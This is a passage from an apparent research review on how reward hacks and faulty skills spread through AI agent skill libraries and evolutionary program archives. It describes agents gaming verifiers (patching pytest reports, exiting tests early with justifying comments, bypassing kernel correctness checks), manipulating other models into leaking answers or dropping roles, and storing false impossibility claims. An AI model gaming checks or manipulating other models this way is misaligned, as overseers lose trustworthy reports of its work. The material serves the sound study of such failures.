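Another experiment tested persistence. In both conditions, the agent kept records of its attempts and could have a model turn them into guidance for the current task. The agent discarded this guidance after the task in one condition and stored it for later use in the other. The table shows success on held-out tasks, including some from WebShop, a simulated online shop.

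| Model and tasks | Guidance discarded | Guidance stored | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% | −28.0 |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% | −12.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% | −3.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% | −6.7 |

Storing the guidance lowered success in all four settings, and by much more for Llama. In a broader comparison across nine model-benchmark pairs, agents that stored only records of their attempts averaged 53.5%, compared with 49.0% for those that stored only written rules and 49.3% for those that stored both.

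Correct rules could also cause these losses, because guidance written for one task can mislead an agent on another. Errors can also return through the records of attempts, which the agent kept in both conditions. Wang and colleagues' results are good evidence that keeping written rules can hurt performance, but only weak evidence that reproduced errors are the reason.

A smaller test isolates the effect of a false rule. For 30 tasks in AppWorld, the simulated set of apps, GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of skills with the same purpose, one containing a correct rule and the other an incorrect one. Qwen3-Coder-Next passed 23% of the tasks without skills, 40% with the correct skills and 20% with the incorrect ones. It therefore passed about one task fewer with the incorrect skills than with none. Perhaps the model tried something else when an incorrect rule failed, but a shortcut that passes the verifier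 would produce no failure to prompt that change.

### Successful memories under changed conditions

The skills described so far were flawed or unsuitable from the start, but a good skill can also become a bad one when its surroundings change. In *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave household agents in ALFWorld a pool of 252 successful attempts, with ten retrieved for each task. ("Embodied" agents act in a physical or simulated space.) Some commands in these attempts used an older format that the current version of the task no longer accepted.

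An agent running on Qwen2.5-14B completed 72.4% of 134 tasks without retrieved memories, but 20.1% with the old successes in its context. The completion rate fell from 87.3% to 69.4% with the larger Qwen2.5-72B, and from 78.4% to 59.7% with the newer GPT-5.4 mini.

The old commands were the main cause. When Li and colleagues cut the memories from about 15,400 tokens to 2,000, the smaller model's success rate rose only to 23.1%. When they kept the full length and updated the commands, changing 19 of 877 lines, it rose to 82.1%. Memories the agent had collected under the current format also raised the rate, from 72.4% to 79.9%.

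No check when the memories were stored could have caught this fault, because the original attempts had genuinely succeeded. The result also shows how closely an agent may follow its examples. The smaller model could complete most of the tasks on its own, but a few outdated lines in otherwise relevant memories made it fail.

### A robot library that stored failures as facts

In the other embodied case, agents stored conclusions about what could not be done. *Skeptic* (Sun, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated robot arm controlled by programs that Qwen3.8-27B writes. It starts from an existing system, ASPIRE, in which a coordinator gives each task to a worker. The worker revises its program over several attempts and proposes lessons for a shared library. A verifier, a fresh session of the same model, tries to reproduce each lesson from its description. If it succeeds, the lesson enters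 the library, where later workers can read it.

One task was to put a plate on top of a cabinet. The worker's program failed in all 15 practice scenes. The coordinator then wrote in the library that the grasp was infeasible and that later tasks involving wide rims could stop after a single probe. No verifier had tested this claim. When a worker tried the plate task again, it read the note and succeeded in none of 50 test scenes. The claim was false. In a run with Sun and colleagues' improved system, a worker used a skill learned on another task to pinch the plate by its rim, and succeeded in 98% of test scenes.

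A second false claim entered the library even though a verifier tested it. A worker had failed in all 15 practice scenes to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket, and proposed the lesson that a narrow, top-heavy bottle could not be placed there. The verifier followed the worker's description and failed too. This failure counted as confirmation, so the verifier's own lack of skill helped get the lesson approved. The worker on the next task, which involved a bottle of tomato sauce in the same scene, cited the lesson and succeeded in none of 50 test scenes. In another run of the same system, a worker put the salad dressing in the basket in 88% of scenes.

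Both claims are false-positive skills, but they aren't reward hacks, since nobody gained a pass by making them. They can be especially persistent because agents that follow a note not to try something don't make the attempts that would prove it wrong. A skill that recommends a bad action, by contrast, may fail visibly when an agent uses it.

It is less certain how much harm the notes did. The plate task had already failed before the coordinator wrote its note. The tomato sauce task also scored zero in the run where the salad dressing task had succeeded, although the coordinator had put off the tomato sauce task in that run. Sun and colleagues audited 60 tasks and found false claims of impossibility on an average of 19.5 tasks per run, but they recorded no case of such a claim passing from one task to another through the library. That is hard to reconcile with the bottle example, in which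 the worker cited the library's lesson. The audit did find three tasks, all in one run, that the coordinator closed by reusing its conclusion about a related task.

Another experiment suggests that false notes were only part of the problem. Sun and colleagues took seven tasks on which the model had never succeeded, removed or rewrote every claim in its library that something was impossible, and required workers to try three different strategies before giving up. The workers then succeeded in 9 of 350 test scenes, all on the plate task. With a library Claude Opus 5.5 had prepared for the same tasks, they succeeded in 342. Deleting the false claims let the model keep trying, but on most of these tasks it also needed a strategy it could not find on its own.

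## Have exploits spread unplanned in systems that build on stored programs?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers planted a cheat or built the task around one. Evolutionary search is a place to look for unplanned spread, because it stores programs and has a language model write new ones from them. Three well-known systems of this kind produced exploits while their developers were pursuing other goals.

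For an exploit to spread, the system must find it, store it, and pass it on to later programs. All three systems clearly found exploits. Only AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, provides good evidence that later programs inherited them.

### How an evolutionary archive works

An evolutionary archive is a store of programs and their scores. The search repeats a cycle:

1. It picks one or more stored programs as parents, usually favouring those with high scores.
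2. A language model reads the parents and writes a changed version.
3. An evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
4. The program goes into the archive with its score, in some systems only if it passes a basic test.

The evaluator acts as the verifier, but it gives a score instead of a pass or fail. An exploit that enters the store with a high score ranks above other programs, so the search will keep choosing it as a model for new ones.

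Exploits gain most when scores have no upper limit. For example, suppose an archive holds ten programs and the search picks parents in proportion to their scores. The score is how many times faster a program runs than a standard version. Nine legitimate programs each score 2 and an exploit scores 50, so the exploit's chance of being the next parent is 50 / (9 × 2 + 50), or 74%. If the score were instead the percentage of test tasks solved, the exploit could score at most 100. Against nine legitimate programs that each solve 40%, its chance would be 100 / (9 × 40 + 100), or 22%.

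A child program doesn't always inherit its parent's exploit, since the model may rewrite that part of the code. Two programs may also share an exploit because the same model found the same flaw twice. So a large number of exploits in an archive doesn't prove that programs inherited them.

An archive also differs from a skill library in that its programs are often attempts at a single task, scored by the same evaluator. An exploit that worked for one program should therefore work for programs derived from it, whereas a stored skill has to carry over to a different task.

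### Sakana AI's GPU programs

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes kernels, which are small programs that carry out operations on graphics processors (GPUs). Sakana claimed that some kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than the versions in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), an outside reader examined some of the kernels and found that the system had cheated. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), Sakana acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check "in a number of cases".

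The system had therefore found an exploit. An outsider could examine kernels that used it, so the system must have kept them. It's less clear whether kernels inherited the exploit, because the "number of cases" could be copies of one discovery or several separate discoveries of the same flaw.

The design of the search would have made it easy for new kernels to inherit exploits from stored ones. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of the system. For each new kernel, a language model sees up to five stored kernels that passed the correctness check, sorted from slowest to fastest so that it can work out what makes a kernel fast. The system generates eight proposals at a time, has other models screen them for errors, runs the best four on a GPU, and adds those four to the archive with their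 results. A kernel with a false speedup would appear last in the list, as the best example to learn from.

Lange and colleagues compared this method with showing the model either only the best kernel or ten random kernels. The sorted list of five gave the most consistent improvement. The list helps the search build on good kernels, but it would also help it build on an exploit.

Separately, the paper reports flaws in some tasks in KernelBench, a standard set of kernel-writing tasks. The system's average speedup across 200 tasks was 3.13, but it fell to 1.49 when Lange and colleagues excluded flawed tasks. They list 88 of the 200 as flawed.

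Some false speedups on those tasks involved no cheating. One kernel ran 51 times faster than the PyTorch version, mainly because that version did a lot of unnecessary work. The kernel was legitimate, but its score was misleading. Another task was set up so that the correct answer was the same for every input, and a kernel that returned that fixed answer ran 124 times faster. This kernel is a shortcut, because it would give wrong answers if the dimensions of the problem changed. The fall from 3.13 to 1.49 therefore shows how much the benchmark inflated the results, not what share of the archive was exploits.

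Lange and colleagues built a new benchmark, robust-kbench, which tests each kernel with several inputs and starting states. Others have restricted what agents can change. The system in *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) also builds on its current best kernel, but its agents can edit only the kernel, not the benchmark code. This stops an agent from rewriting the grader, but a kernel can still exploit a flaw that the grader already has, and the next round could then start from that kernel.

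### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes coding agents that rewrite their own code. Each agent combines a language model with fixed weights and Python code that defines its tools and workflow. A parent agent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code, which creates a new agent.

The new agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. The search is more likely to pick an agent as the next parent if it has a higher score and fewer working children. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, the set of software repair tasks, rose from 20% to 50%.

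Of the three systems, this one is the most like a skill library, because agents inherit tools they can use on many tasks. Useful changes clearly did spread. One early agent became the ancestor of a large group of later ones, and the researchers could list every change that led to the best agent, including better tools for viewing and editing files.

The exploit appeared in a separate experiment, in which the researchers tried to use the same process to reduce hallucinated tool use, where an agent claims to have used a tool when it hasn't. One agent scored highly on the hallucination measure without solving the problem. Such gaming was more frequent when the researchers did not hide the scoring functions from the agents. The researchers documented only the discovery of the exploit. The agent would have qualified for the archive under the main experiment's rule if it could still edit code,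 but that doesn't show that any later agent inherited the exploit.

The main experiment offers some evidence that most of the improvement was real. Zhang and colleagues took the best agent from the SWE-bench search and tested it on Polyglot, a set of coding tasks in several languages that the search had not used. It solved 28.9% of them, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. An exploit specific to SWE-bench would not have helped there. The best agent from a Polyglot search solved 24.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the original. Because this gain is smaller, more of the improvement from the Polyglot search may have been specific to Polyglot, although that could reflect legitimate specialisation rather than exploits.

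Zhang and colleagues report no harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents, but they warn that if a benchmark misses some properties people want, the process could amplify misalignment from one generation to the next. Their archive records each agent's parent and changes, so a researcher could study this by looking for an exploit in the children of the agent that found it and comparing them with the children of agents without the exploit.

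The question may matter more for later systems. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a score for each clade (an agent and all its descendants). If descendants inherited an exploit, the exploit could raise the clade's score, so the search might favour lineages that pass exploits on.

### AlphaEvolve's mathematical searches

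*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes the use of AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. In its usual mode, AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for a mathematical object, such as an arrangement of points on a sphere. The evaluator gives each program a fixed amount of time and scores the best object it finds.

A new program also starts from the best object found so far and tries to improve it. An exploit could therefore spread if a new program copied it from a parent's code or started from an invalid object to which the evaluator had given a high score. In the second case, the new program would build on a false result even if its parent's code contained no exploit.

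Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited flaws in the set-up instead of finding genuine solutions. Some evaluators checked a condition only at a sample of points when it had to hold everywhere, and others relied on cheap, unreliable language models.

The first problem Georgiev and colleagues attempted was about how much a function overlaps with a shifted copy of itself, which the evaluator estimated numerically. AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing a highly irregular function whose overlap the evaluator miscalculated, giving it an impossibly high score. They say they would now allow only step functions with fixed step sizes, a restriction that had worked on similar problems, but they don't report trying it on this one. Since the search kept arriving at this kind of exploit, finding it in many programs would not show that those programs had inherited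 it from earlier ones.

Another problem concerned graphs, which are networks of points joined by links. The task was to find the lowest possible density of triangles, meaning sets of three points all linked to one another, for each density of links. Each program proposed 100 graphs. The evaluator plotted each graph's link and triangle densities, joined the plotted points with straight lines, and gave higher scores for a smaller area under the lines. But the true curve of minimum triangle density bulges upwards between some plotted points, so a straight line can pass below it, through combinations of densities that no graph can have. AlphaEvolve spaced the plotted points to exploit this as much as possible.

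The researchers noticed the exploit because the score was better than the proven optimum. They changed the evaluator to count only the area that the proposed graphs could justify, and the search then converged on the correct curve. Unsolved problems have no proven optimum, so researchers can't catch exploits in them this way.

In both cases, the high scores would have made the programs likely to be selected as parents, but the paper doesn't show what their descendants inherited. Two further experiments, in which the programs AlphaEvolve wrote could send questions to language models, come closer to showing this.

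One was a guessing game in which a program had to identify a hidden mathematical function and could pay to question a cheap language model that knew the answer. The researchers had told this model never to reveal the function completely, but AlphaEvolve eventually found questions that made the model repeat it in its reply. From then on, the best programs "just optimized how quickly they could trick" the model. They improved an exploit that earlier programs had found, rather than a method for identifying functions.

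Georgiev and colleagues fixed this by limiting the model to "yes" or "no" and treating any other answer as "yes". The model's answers were still often wrong, and the resulting programs were less reliable than the team had hoped.

The other experiment used a logic puzzle. Three guards stand in front of three doors, which hide $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and one tells the truth only about the prize behind the first door. Cheap language models played the guards. A program could ask two yes/no questions before choosing a door, and its score was its average winnings over all 36 arrangements of guards and prizes.

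AlphaEvolve soon found questions that would guarantee $110 if the guards followed their rules. But the programs won only $83 on average, because the models playing the guards often misunderstood the complicated questions. Clearer wording raised the average to $93 and then $94. Later programs tried to manipulate the models instead, for instance by telling a guard to drop its role and answer truthfully. Their average winnings rose from $96 to $98, then to $103, and finally to the maximum of $110.

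These examples are selected snapshots, and the paper doesn't list each program's parents. But inheritance is the most natural explanation in both experiments, because AlphaEvolve writes new programs from its better-scoring ones, and step-by-step improvement of the same trick would be unlikely if each program had discovered it separately. Comments in the code may also have helped the exploits spread. Some of the evolved code included comments describing the guard model as the main obstacle, and a language model that reads a parent program also reads its comments.

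An evaluator can also encourage exploits by underrating honest work. In the puzzle, the first strategy was logically perfect but scored only $83, which left room for manipulation to score higher. Vaid's agents similarly cheated more after they saw honest code fail.

Both experiments used artificial tasks, and the exploits spread only among programs written for the same task. The experiments show that an exploit can be passed on and refined without anyone planning it, but not that it would spread to the varied tasks for which an agent uses a skill library.

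For other problems, Georgiev and colleagues tightened the evaluators in advance or checked the results afterwards. In a search for certain polynomials, they used a coarse check during the search and a finer one on the finished results. A final check can catch a false result, but many generations of programs may have built on it by then. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), a later paper that uses AlphaEvolve, makes it the mathematician's job to design scores that reflect the intended mathematics.

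### Do exploits become more common as a search continues?

If later programs inherit exploits, hacking should become more common over the course of a search. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* reports that it did. Across thousands of runs, agents built on three leading models and five agent designs repeatedly tried to improve a program. The agents saw their scores on one set of tests, and the researchers also measured performance on a hidden set. A run counted as reward hacking if the program improved on the visible tests but not on the hidden ones.

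By this definition, 73.8% of runs on KernelBench and 46.8% on ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm-design problems, were hacks. The rate rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Prompting agents to criticise their own work lowered the rate on KernelBench by about 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases. It did not consistently reduce hacking on ALE-Bench and increased it in some settings.

This broad definition covers programs that merely overfit the visible tests as well as those that exploit a flaw in the grading. Inherited exploits may explain the rise over time, but more steps also give an agent more chances to find new exploits, and genuine improvements may become harder to find. To separate these explanations, researchers could restart the same search from step 10 twice, once with its hacked programs and once with honest replacements.

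## When does one exploit take over, and when does it die out?

Exploits and honest solutions enter the same store, so an exploit becomes more common only if its copies arrive faster than honest solutions do. Hu and colleagues express this balance as the propagation factor R, the multiple by which a small share of hacks grows or shrinks from one generation of agents to the next.

### The propagation factor

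Their model describes a chain of agents. Each agent makes many attempts at programming tasks, and before each attempt it sees k examples drawn from the previous agent's passing solutions. Let x be the share of hacks among those solutions. The next agent's response depends on two probabilities:

- θ is the chance that it submits a hack when exactly one of the k examples is a hack.
- u is the chance that it passes without a confirmed hack when none of the examples is a hack.

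If x is small, the next agent's share of hacks follows in four steps:

1. The chance that exactly one of the k examples is a hack is about kx. With five examples and x at 2%, it is about 9%. The chance of two or more is only 0.4%, so the model can ignore it.
2. An agent that sees one hack submits a hack with probability θ, so about kxθ of all attempts produce one.
3. Nearly all the other attempts follow clean examples, so about u of all attempts pass without a hack.
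4. Only passing solutions go to the next agent, so the new share of hacks is about kxθ / (kxθ + u). Because kxθ is small compared with u, this is close to (kθ/u)x.

The propagation factor is therefore

R = kθ / u,

and a small share x becomes about Rx. The table works this out for 1,000 attempts with k = 5, θ = 0.1 and x = 2%.

| | Easier tasks (u = 0.8) | Harder tasks (u = 0.3) |
|---|---:|---:|
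| Attempts with one hack in view | about 100 | about 100 |
| New hacks | 10 | 10 |
| Other passes | about 800 | about 300 |
| New share of hacks | 1.2% | 3.2% |
| R | 0.63 | 1.67 |

The agents copy equally often in both columns. The number of other passes makes the share fall on the easier tasks and rise on the harder ones. With these values of k and θ, the turning point is a success rate of 50%.

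Hu and colleagues prove this result as a theorem under several assumptions. The examples are drawn independently at random from the previous agent's passing solutions, with each solution equally likely to be chosen. The agent's response depends only on how many of its examples are hacks, so the mix of tasks, the evaluator and the style of the hacks must stay the same along the chain. Agents never hack unless they see a hacked example, and they sometimes pass without hacking (u is above zero). The theorem describes averages over many attempts.

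When agents make few attempts, an exploit can disappear by chance even if R is above 1. In the harder column, each attempt has about a 1% chance of producing a hack. An agent that made only 20 attempts would produce none about 82% of the time, leaving the next agent with nothing to copy.

An R below 1 also doesn't guarantee that an exploit will die out, because the theorem covers only small shares. Suppose an agent hacks 10% of the time when one or two of its five examples are hacks and always hacks when three or more are, and 80% of its honest attempts pass. R is then 0.63, and a share of 2% shrinks. But the share starts to grow once it passes about 35%, and a share of 50% grows to about 60% in the next generation. A batch of hard tasks could push a library past 35% at once. In the earlier example of a weak verifier, exploits made up 41% of the skills stored from hard tasks.

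If agents sometimes invent the hack themselves, new cases keep appearing, and copying multiplies them. If they did so in 1% of attempts on the easier tasks, the hack's share would settle at roughly 3%, compared with 1.2% without copying.

### What happened along real chains

Hu and colleagues tested the model with chains of six agents, all running on the same language model. The first agent saw passing solutions from one of the two small models trained to hack. Each later agent saw only the previous agent's passing solutions to other tasks, with any hacks left in. On the full set of 163 problems, honest passes generally diluted the hacks along the chain.

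The researchers then repeated the chains on hard tasks, which they defined for each model as tasks it solved in at most four of eight attempts without examples. Hacks persisted much better on these tasks. The file that changes pytest's reports stayed common among Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 agents and persisted at declining rates in several other models. The command that ends the test run early persisted in Claude Opus 5 and spread in Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether agents saw three, five or ten examples.

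As hacks spread in Gemini 3.1 Pro's chains, the comments in the hacked code also changed. Claude Opus 4.8 rated how well these comments justified the early exit, from 0 for no justification to 5 for one that might convince a careful engineer. The share of hacks with a justification and the average rating both rose along the chain, although nobody had asked the agents to defend the hack. One possible reason is selection, since agents would copy hacks with persuasive comments more often.

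To estimate R directly, Hu and colleagues measured how often two Gemini models hacked after seeing one hack and four correct solutions, and how often they succeeded after seeing five correct solutions. R was below 1 for Gemini 3.5 Flash on both the full and hard sets, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the full set, and hacking declined in the chains in all three cases. On hard tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's R was below 1 for hacks without a justification but 3.40 for hacks with one (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34). An R of 3.40 means that the model produced about two hacks when one of the five examples was a hack for every three correct solutions it produced when all five were correct.

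In those chains, the share of hacks jumped between the second and third agents, as justifications became widespread. An exploit that starts out too weak to spread can therefore spread later. Such a change violates the theorem's assumption that θ stays fixed, so an early estimate of R can be too low.

Another experiment changed the supply of honest work while keeping the model and the tasks the same. The researchers mixed extra correct solutions into the pool from which Gemini 3.1 Pro's passing examples came. If π is the share of extra solutions in the pool before the evaluator removes the failures, the propagation factor becomes

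R(π) = (1 − π)kθ / ((1 − π)u + π).

They predicted from their measurements that R would fall to 1 when extra solutions made up about 53% of the pool. The hacks spread with no extra solutions, persisted at 36%, and declined at 53% and 69%. At 69%, all three chains had stopped passing on hacks by the third agent. This is good evidence that honest passes limit a hack's spread, although it comes from one model and one kind of hack.

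A check between generations that accepts hacks at a rate a_H and other passes at a rate a_N multiplies R by a_H/a_N. If R is 1.67 without the check, the check would have to accept hacks less than 60% as often as other passes to stop the exploit from spreading.

### When a model merges several solutions

Some systems combine several solutions into one instead of passing them on as separate examples. Hu and colleagues had models write one final answer from four candidates, including three clean ones from Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. As in the chains, hacks survived mainly where honest work had failed.

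When the hack was the only solution that passed, Claude Opus 4.7 kept the early exit in 42.7% of cases, nearly twice its rate for the reporting file. These rates are rough because, judging by the increments between the percentages, they cover only about 13 tasks for the reporting file and 32 for the early exit.

In a merge, one honest solution to the same task displaced the hack almost every time. This is stronger protection than in a chain, where extra honest solutions dilute a hack among examples from other tasks. The difference suggests that, in a skill library, an honest skill for the same job as a hacked one may protect later tasks better than many honest skills for other jobs.

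### A library that keeps its old entries

In Hu and colleagues' chains, each generation replaces the last, whereas many skill libraries keep their old entries and add new ones. The following adaptation of the formula is an illustration, not a result from their paper. Suppose a library has n old entries, a share x of which are hacks, and agents add m new entries after seeing random examples from it. The old entries include nx hacks, and the new ones include about mRx. The new share is

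(nx + mRx) / (n + m) = x[1 + m(R − 1)/(n + m)].

The threshold is still R = 1, since the expression in brackets is above 1 only if R is. But the old entries slow both growth and decline. With n = 100, m = 20 and x = 2%, the library starts with two hacks. The table also shows the result of adding 20 entries in each of ten rounds. Fractional numbers of hacks are averages.

| | Share, R = 0.63 | Hacks, R = 0.63 | Share, R = 1.67 | Hacks, R = 1.67 |
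|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Start (100 entries) | 2.0% | 2.0 | 2.0% | 2.0 |
| After 1 round (120 entries) | 1.9% | 2.3 | 2.2% | 2.7 |
| After 10 rounds (300 entries) | 1.3% | 4.0 | 3.9% | 11.7 |

With R at 0.63, the share of hacks falls by about a third over ten rounds, but the number of hacks doubles. Tracking only the share would hide this growth, which matters because each new hack is another skill that a search might return, perhaps for a kind of task that had no hacked skill before.

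A library that never deletes anything also can't lose an exploit by chance. Even with R at 1.67, the first 20 new entries would contain no hacks about half the time. That would end the spread in a chain, but the library would still contain the two original hacks in the next round.

An experiment with real skill libraries suggests that dilution can be even weaker. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents batches of malicious tasks, such as writing a program that sends private files to an outside address, and let them write skills from the experience. They then cleared everything except the library and gave the agents harmless tasks. In two combinations of agent and skill-writing method, the agents did harm on an average of 16.0% of these tasks after no malicious batches, 35.3% after one and 41.3% after three. Mixing harmless tasks into the same updates changed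 the rate by no more than 2.5 percentage points.

The harmful step probably lasted because it was part of an otherwise useful skill, so later revisions kept it. The formula can't represent such a mixture because it treats each entry as either a hack or honest. These were harmful procedures from malicious requests, not reward hacks, but a shortcut inside a useful skill could last in the same way.

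### What the formula leaves out

Random sampling is the least realistic assumption for a skill library, because agents usually search for skills that match the task. In the earlier example of the easier tasks, R is 0.63 and hacks make up 2% of the library. With random sampling, about 10% of attempts have a hack in view. But the hacked skill might be one that reads spreadsheets. If 30% of tasks involved spreadsheets and the search found the skill each time, hacks would make up about 3.6% of new entries. Their share of the library would then rise, although the formula predicts a fall. If no later task involved a spreadsheet, the skill would never spread.

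The order of tasks matters for the same reason. A bad skill that enters early can influence everything that follows, and *SkillFlow* (2026), a benchmark for agents that build up skills over time, reports that incorrect early skills can cause lasting harm to later performance. If an agent puts every skill in its library into the context, as Shang and colleagues' ungated agent does, no sampling takes place, so even a single hack is in the context on every task, however small its share of the library.

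Many libraries also favour skills with a good record. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang and colleagues tested a version of AutoRefine, a method for maintaining such a library, that scores each skill as

(successes / uses) × log(1 + uses).

Every second round, the system deletes the lowest-scoring fifth of the skills that agents have used at least three times. Suppose a leaky evaluator decides what counts as a success. A hack that passes 19 times out of 20 scores 2.9, and an honest skill that passes 12 times out of 20 scores 1.8. A new honest skill that passes four times out of four scores 1.6, so the system would delete it before the hack.

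A skill can earn credit for work it didn't do. *Which Agent's Skill Should Change?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted harmful skills in the libraries of a team of agents. MASkills, a method for improving skills, gave one harmful skill a positive score and kept raising that score over the next two rounds. This is consistent with MASkills crediting a skill for any success that occurs while the skill is present. The researchers ran each method only once, so the result doesn't show how often this happens.

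Hu and colleagues found a similar bias when a model assigned tasks to other agents. The model chose between an agent trained to hack and three clean ones, and could see their earlier code and how often it had passed. Several models chose the hacking agent more often than they chose a clean version of the same agent. Even if the choosing model doesn't hack, giving the hacking agent more work puts more hacks into any shared store.

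R also counts only new hacks. If a hundred programs call `load_sales` without copying its code, R is zero, even though the shortcut affects all of them. An average R can also hide a few very influential entries. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes an attack that spreads between agents through their memories. Of the agents infected in roughly the first 30 steps of its runs, 43% infected no others, while the top 20% caused 62% of the later infections. A planted attack is only an analogy for a popular skill, but an average R would be equally misleading for a library in which agents use a few skills constantly and ignore the rest.

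Finally, R can't be estimated from how an agent behaves alone or how often it copies once. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, tested four models on 20 scenarios. The models took prohibited actions in 0–5% of normal runs, but in 40–95% of runs that began partway through another agent's unsafe work. The rates for normal runs are little help in estimating θ. The higher rates don't measure θ either, because θ is the response to one hack among several examples. They also leave out the honest passes that R depends on.

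A model doesn't have one R for all tasks either. In Vaid's networks, cheating spread on one problem and not at all on another.

### When an exploit counts as default behaviour

An exploit can spread without becoming what an agent usually does. "Default behaviour" needs a definition that an experiment could test, and one possibility is

D = (eligible tasks on which the agent uses the exploit) / (all eligible tasks).

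A task is eligible if it meets three conditions:

- It is a held-out task, so nobody used it to create the skill.
- The exploit would pass the verifier.
- An honest route exists. For example, the same model, working without the suspect skill, passes a strict evaluator in at least half of eight attempts.

The exploit is default behaviour if D is above 50% when the skill is in the library and much lower when an honest skill of similar length replaces it. The 50% line is a convention, but it matches the ordinary meaning of "usually". Comparing the two cases separates the library's influence from habits the model already had.

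Requiring an honest way to pass excludes some of the most striking results so far, including the 94% cheating rate in Vaid's experiments, where no correct program could pass. It would also exclude most of the hard tasks on which hacks spread through Gemini 3.1 Pro's chains, because the model rarely solved them.

The denominator of D includes tasks on which the agent never opens the skill. If an agent opens the skill on 20% of eligible tasks and uses the exploit on 90% of those, D is 18%, assuming the agent never uses the exploit otherwise. Researchers should report both percentages, because a better search tool could raise the first without changing the agent's willingness to cheat.

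Mao and colleagues come closest to this measurement. Each of their 25 test sequences ends with three harmless tasks that an agent without the learned skills had completed safely. Only the skill library carries over from earlier tasks. All 21 combinations of agent and skill-writing method produced unsafe skills. In the final tasks, agents retrieved unsafe skills in 19 of these combinations and did harm in 15. With one method, EvoSkill, the four agents did harm on 25.3–30.7% of the final tasks. That is well above the near-zero rate without learned skills, but harm did not become the agents' default behavior. All the agents ran on the same language model, MiniMax-M2.7, so other models might give different rates.

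A study of reward hacks could use the same design, with an exploitable verifier in place of the malicious tasks. It would need enough final tasks to show which side of the line D falls on. The refund experiment used ten test requests for each point, which would be too few here, because six exploits in ten tasks are compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%.

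## Which tests before storage keep bad skills out?

A bad skill is easiest to stop before it enters a library, because deleting it later leaves behind whatever agents have already built on it. Yet many libraries check new skills only loosely, especially plain-language ones. In Li's comparison of representative systems, those that store executable code mostly use unit tests or trial runs, while the three that store plain-language lessons have only indirect checks. Several research groups tested stricter checks in 2026. Most of these checks measure whether a skill helps an agent pass its tasks, so they are better at removing skills that hurt performance than skills that help agents cheat.

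### A two-stage gate for written skills

Shang and colleagues designed a gate with three tiers. A new skill starts in the "cold" tier, where the library records it but no agent sees it. It must pass three checks to leave:

1. **Format.** A program checks that the skill has all the required fields, such as a name and a trigger condition, and that each is of the right type.
2. **Replay.** The agent attempts a set of held-out tasks with its current library, and again with the new skill added. The skill passes if the success rate does not fall.
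3. **Semantic review.** A language model reads the skill once and rejects it if it contains invented facts, contradicts existing skills or recommends unsafe actions.

If M is the current library, *s* the new skill and R the success rate on the held-out tasks, the replay condition is

R(M ∪ {*s*}) ≥ R(M).

Ties pass because the measurement is noisy and because a skill that does nothing alone may help in combination with others.

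A skill that passes all three checks moves to the "warm" tier, which the agent still can't see. The second stage looks for skills that work well together, since two individually harmless skills can give conflicting advice. It starts with an empty set and keeps adding whichever skill most improves the success rate on the held-out tasks, averaged over three replays, until no remaining skill raises that rate. The selected skills form the "hot" tier, which all goes into the agent's prompt. The model also can't see rejected skills when it writes the next round's skills, so they can't directly pass on their faults.

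### Results with and without the gate

The main experiment used Terminal-Bench 2, which has 89 difficult tasks in which an agent works in a command-line shell and a program checks the result. Shang and colleagues used 50 tasks for learning and 14 for the gate, and kept 25 for a final test. The agent ran on a model called Hy3 and started with three general skills written by people. With these, it solved 46% of the learning tasks. It then worked through those tasks in five rounds and wrote new skills after each round, and the ungated version kept all of them.

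| Round | Ungated: success | Ungated: skills | Gated: success | Gated: skills |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 48% | 35 | 52% | 5 |
| 2 | 60% | 68 | 58% | 15 |
| 3 | 62% | 105 | 62% | 25 |
| 4 | 52% | 141 | 68% | 30 |
| 5 | 50% | 179 | 72% | 37 |

The two versions were about equal until the third round. After that, the ungated agent lost most of its gains, while the gated one kept improving. By the fifth round, the gated agent solved 59% of the 17 hardest tasks and the ungated one 35%.

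These differences are less certain than they look. The fall from 62% to 50% is about six of the 50 tasks, and the 95% confidence intervals that Shang and colleagues report are about 30 percentage points wide and overlap in the middle rounds. They argue that chance could not produce such different trends, but they report only one five-round run of each version. Because an early skill affects all the later rounds, another run might have peaked at a different point or not at all.

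The agent also wrote its skills from the same 50 tasks used for these scores. On the 25 test tasks, the gated skills raised Hy3's success rate from 32% to 44%, a gain of 12 points instead of 26. Four other models gained 8 to 16 points, or two to four tasks each, from the same skills. This test compared the gated skills only with the three starter skills, so it doesn't show that the gated library beats the ungated one on new Terminal-Bench tasks.

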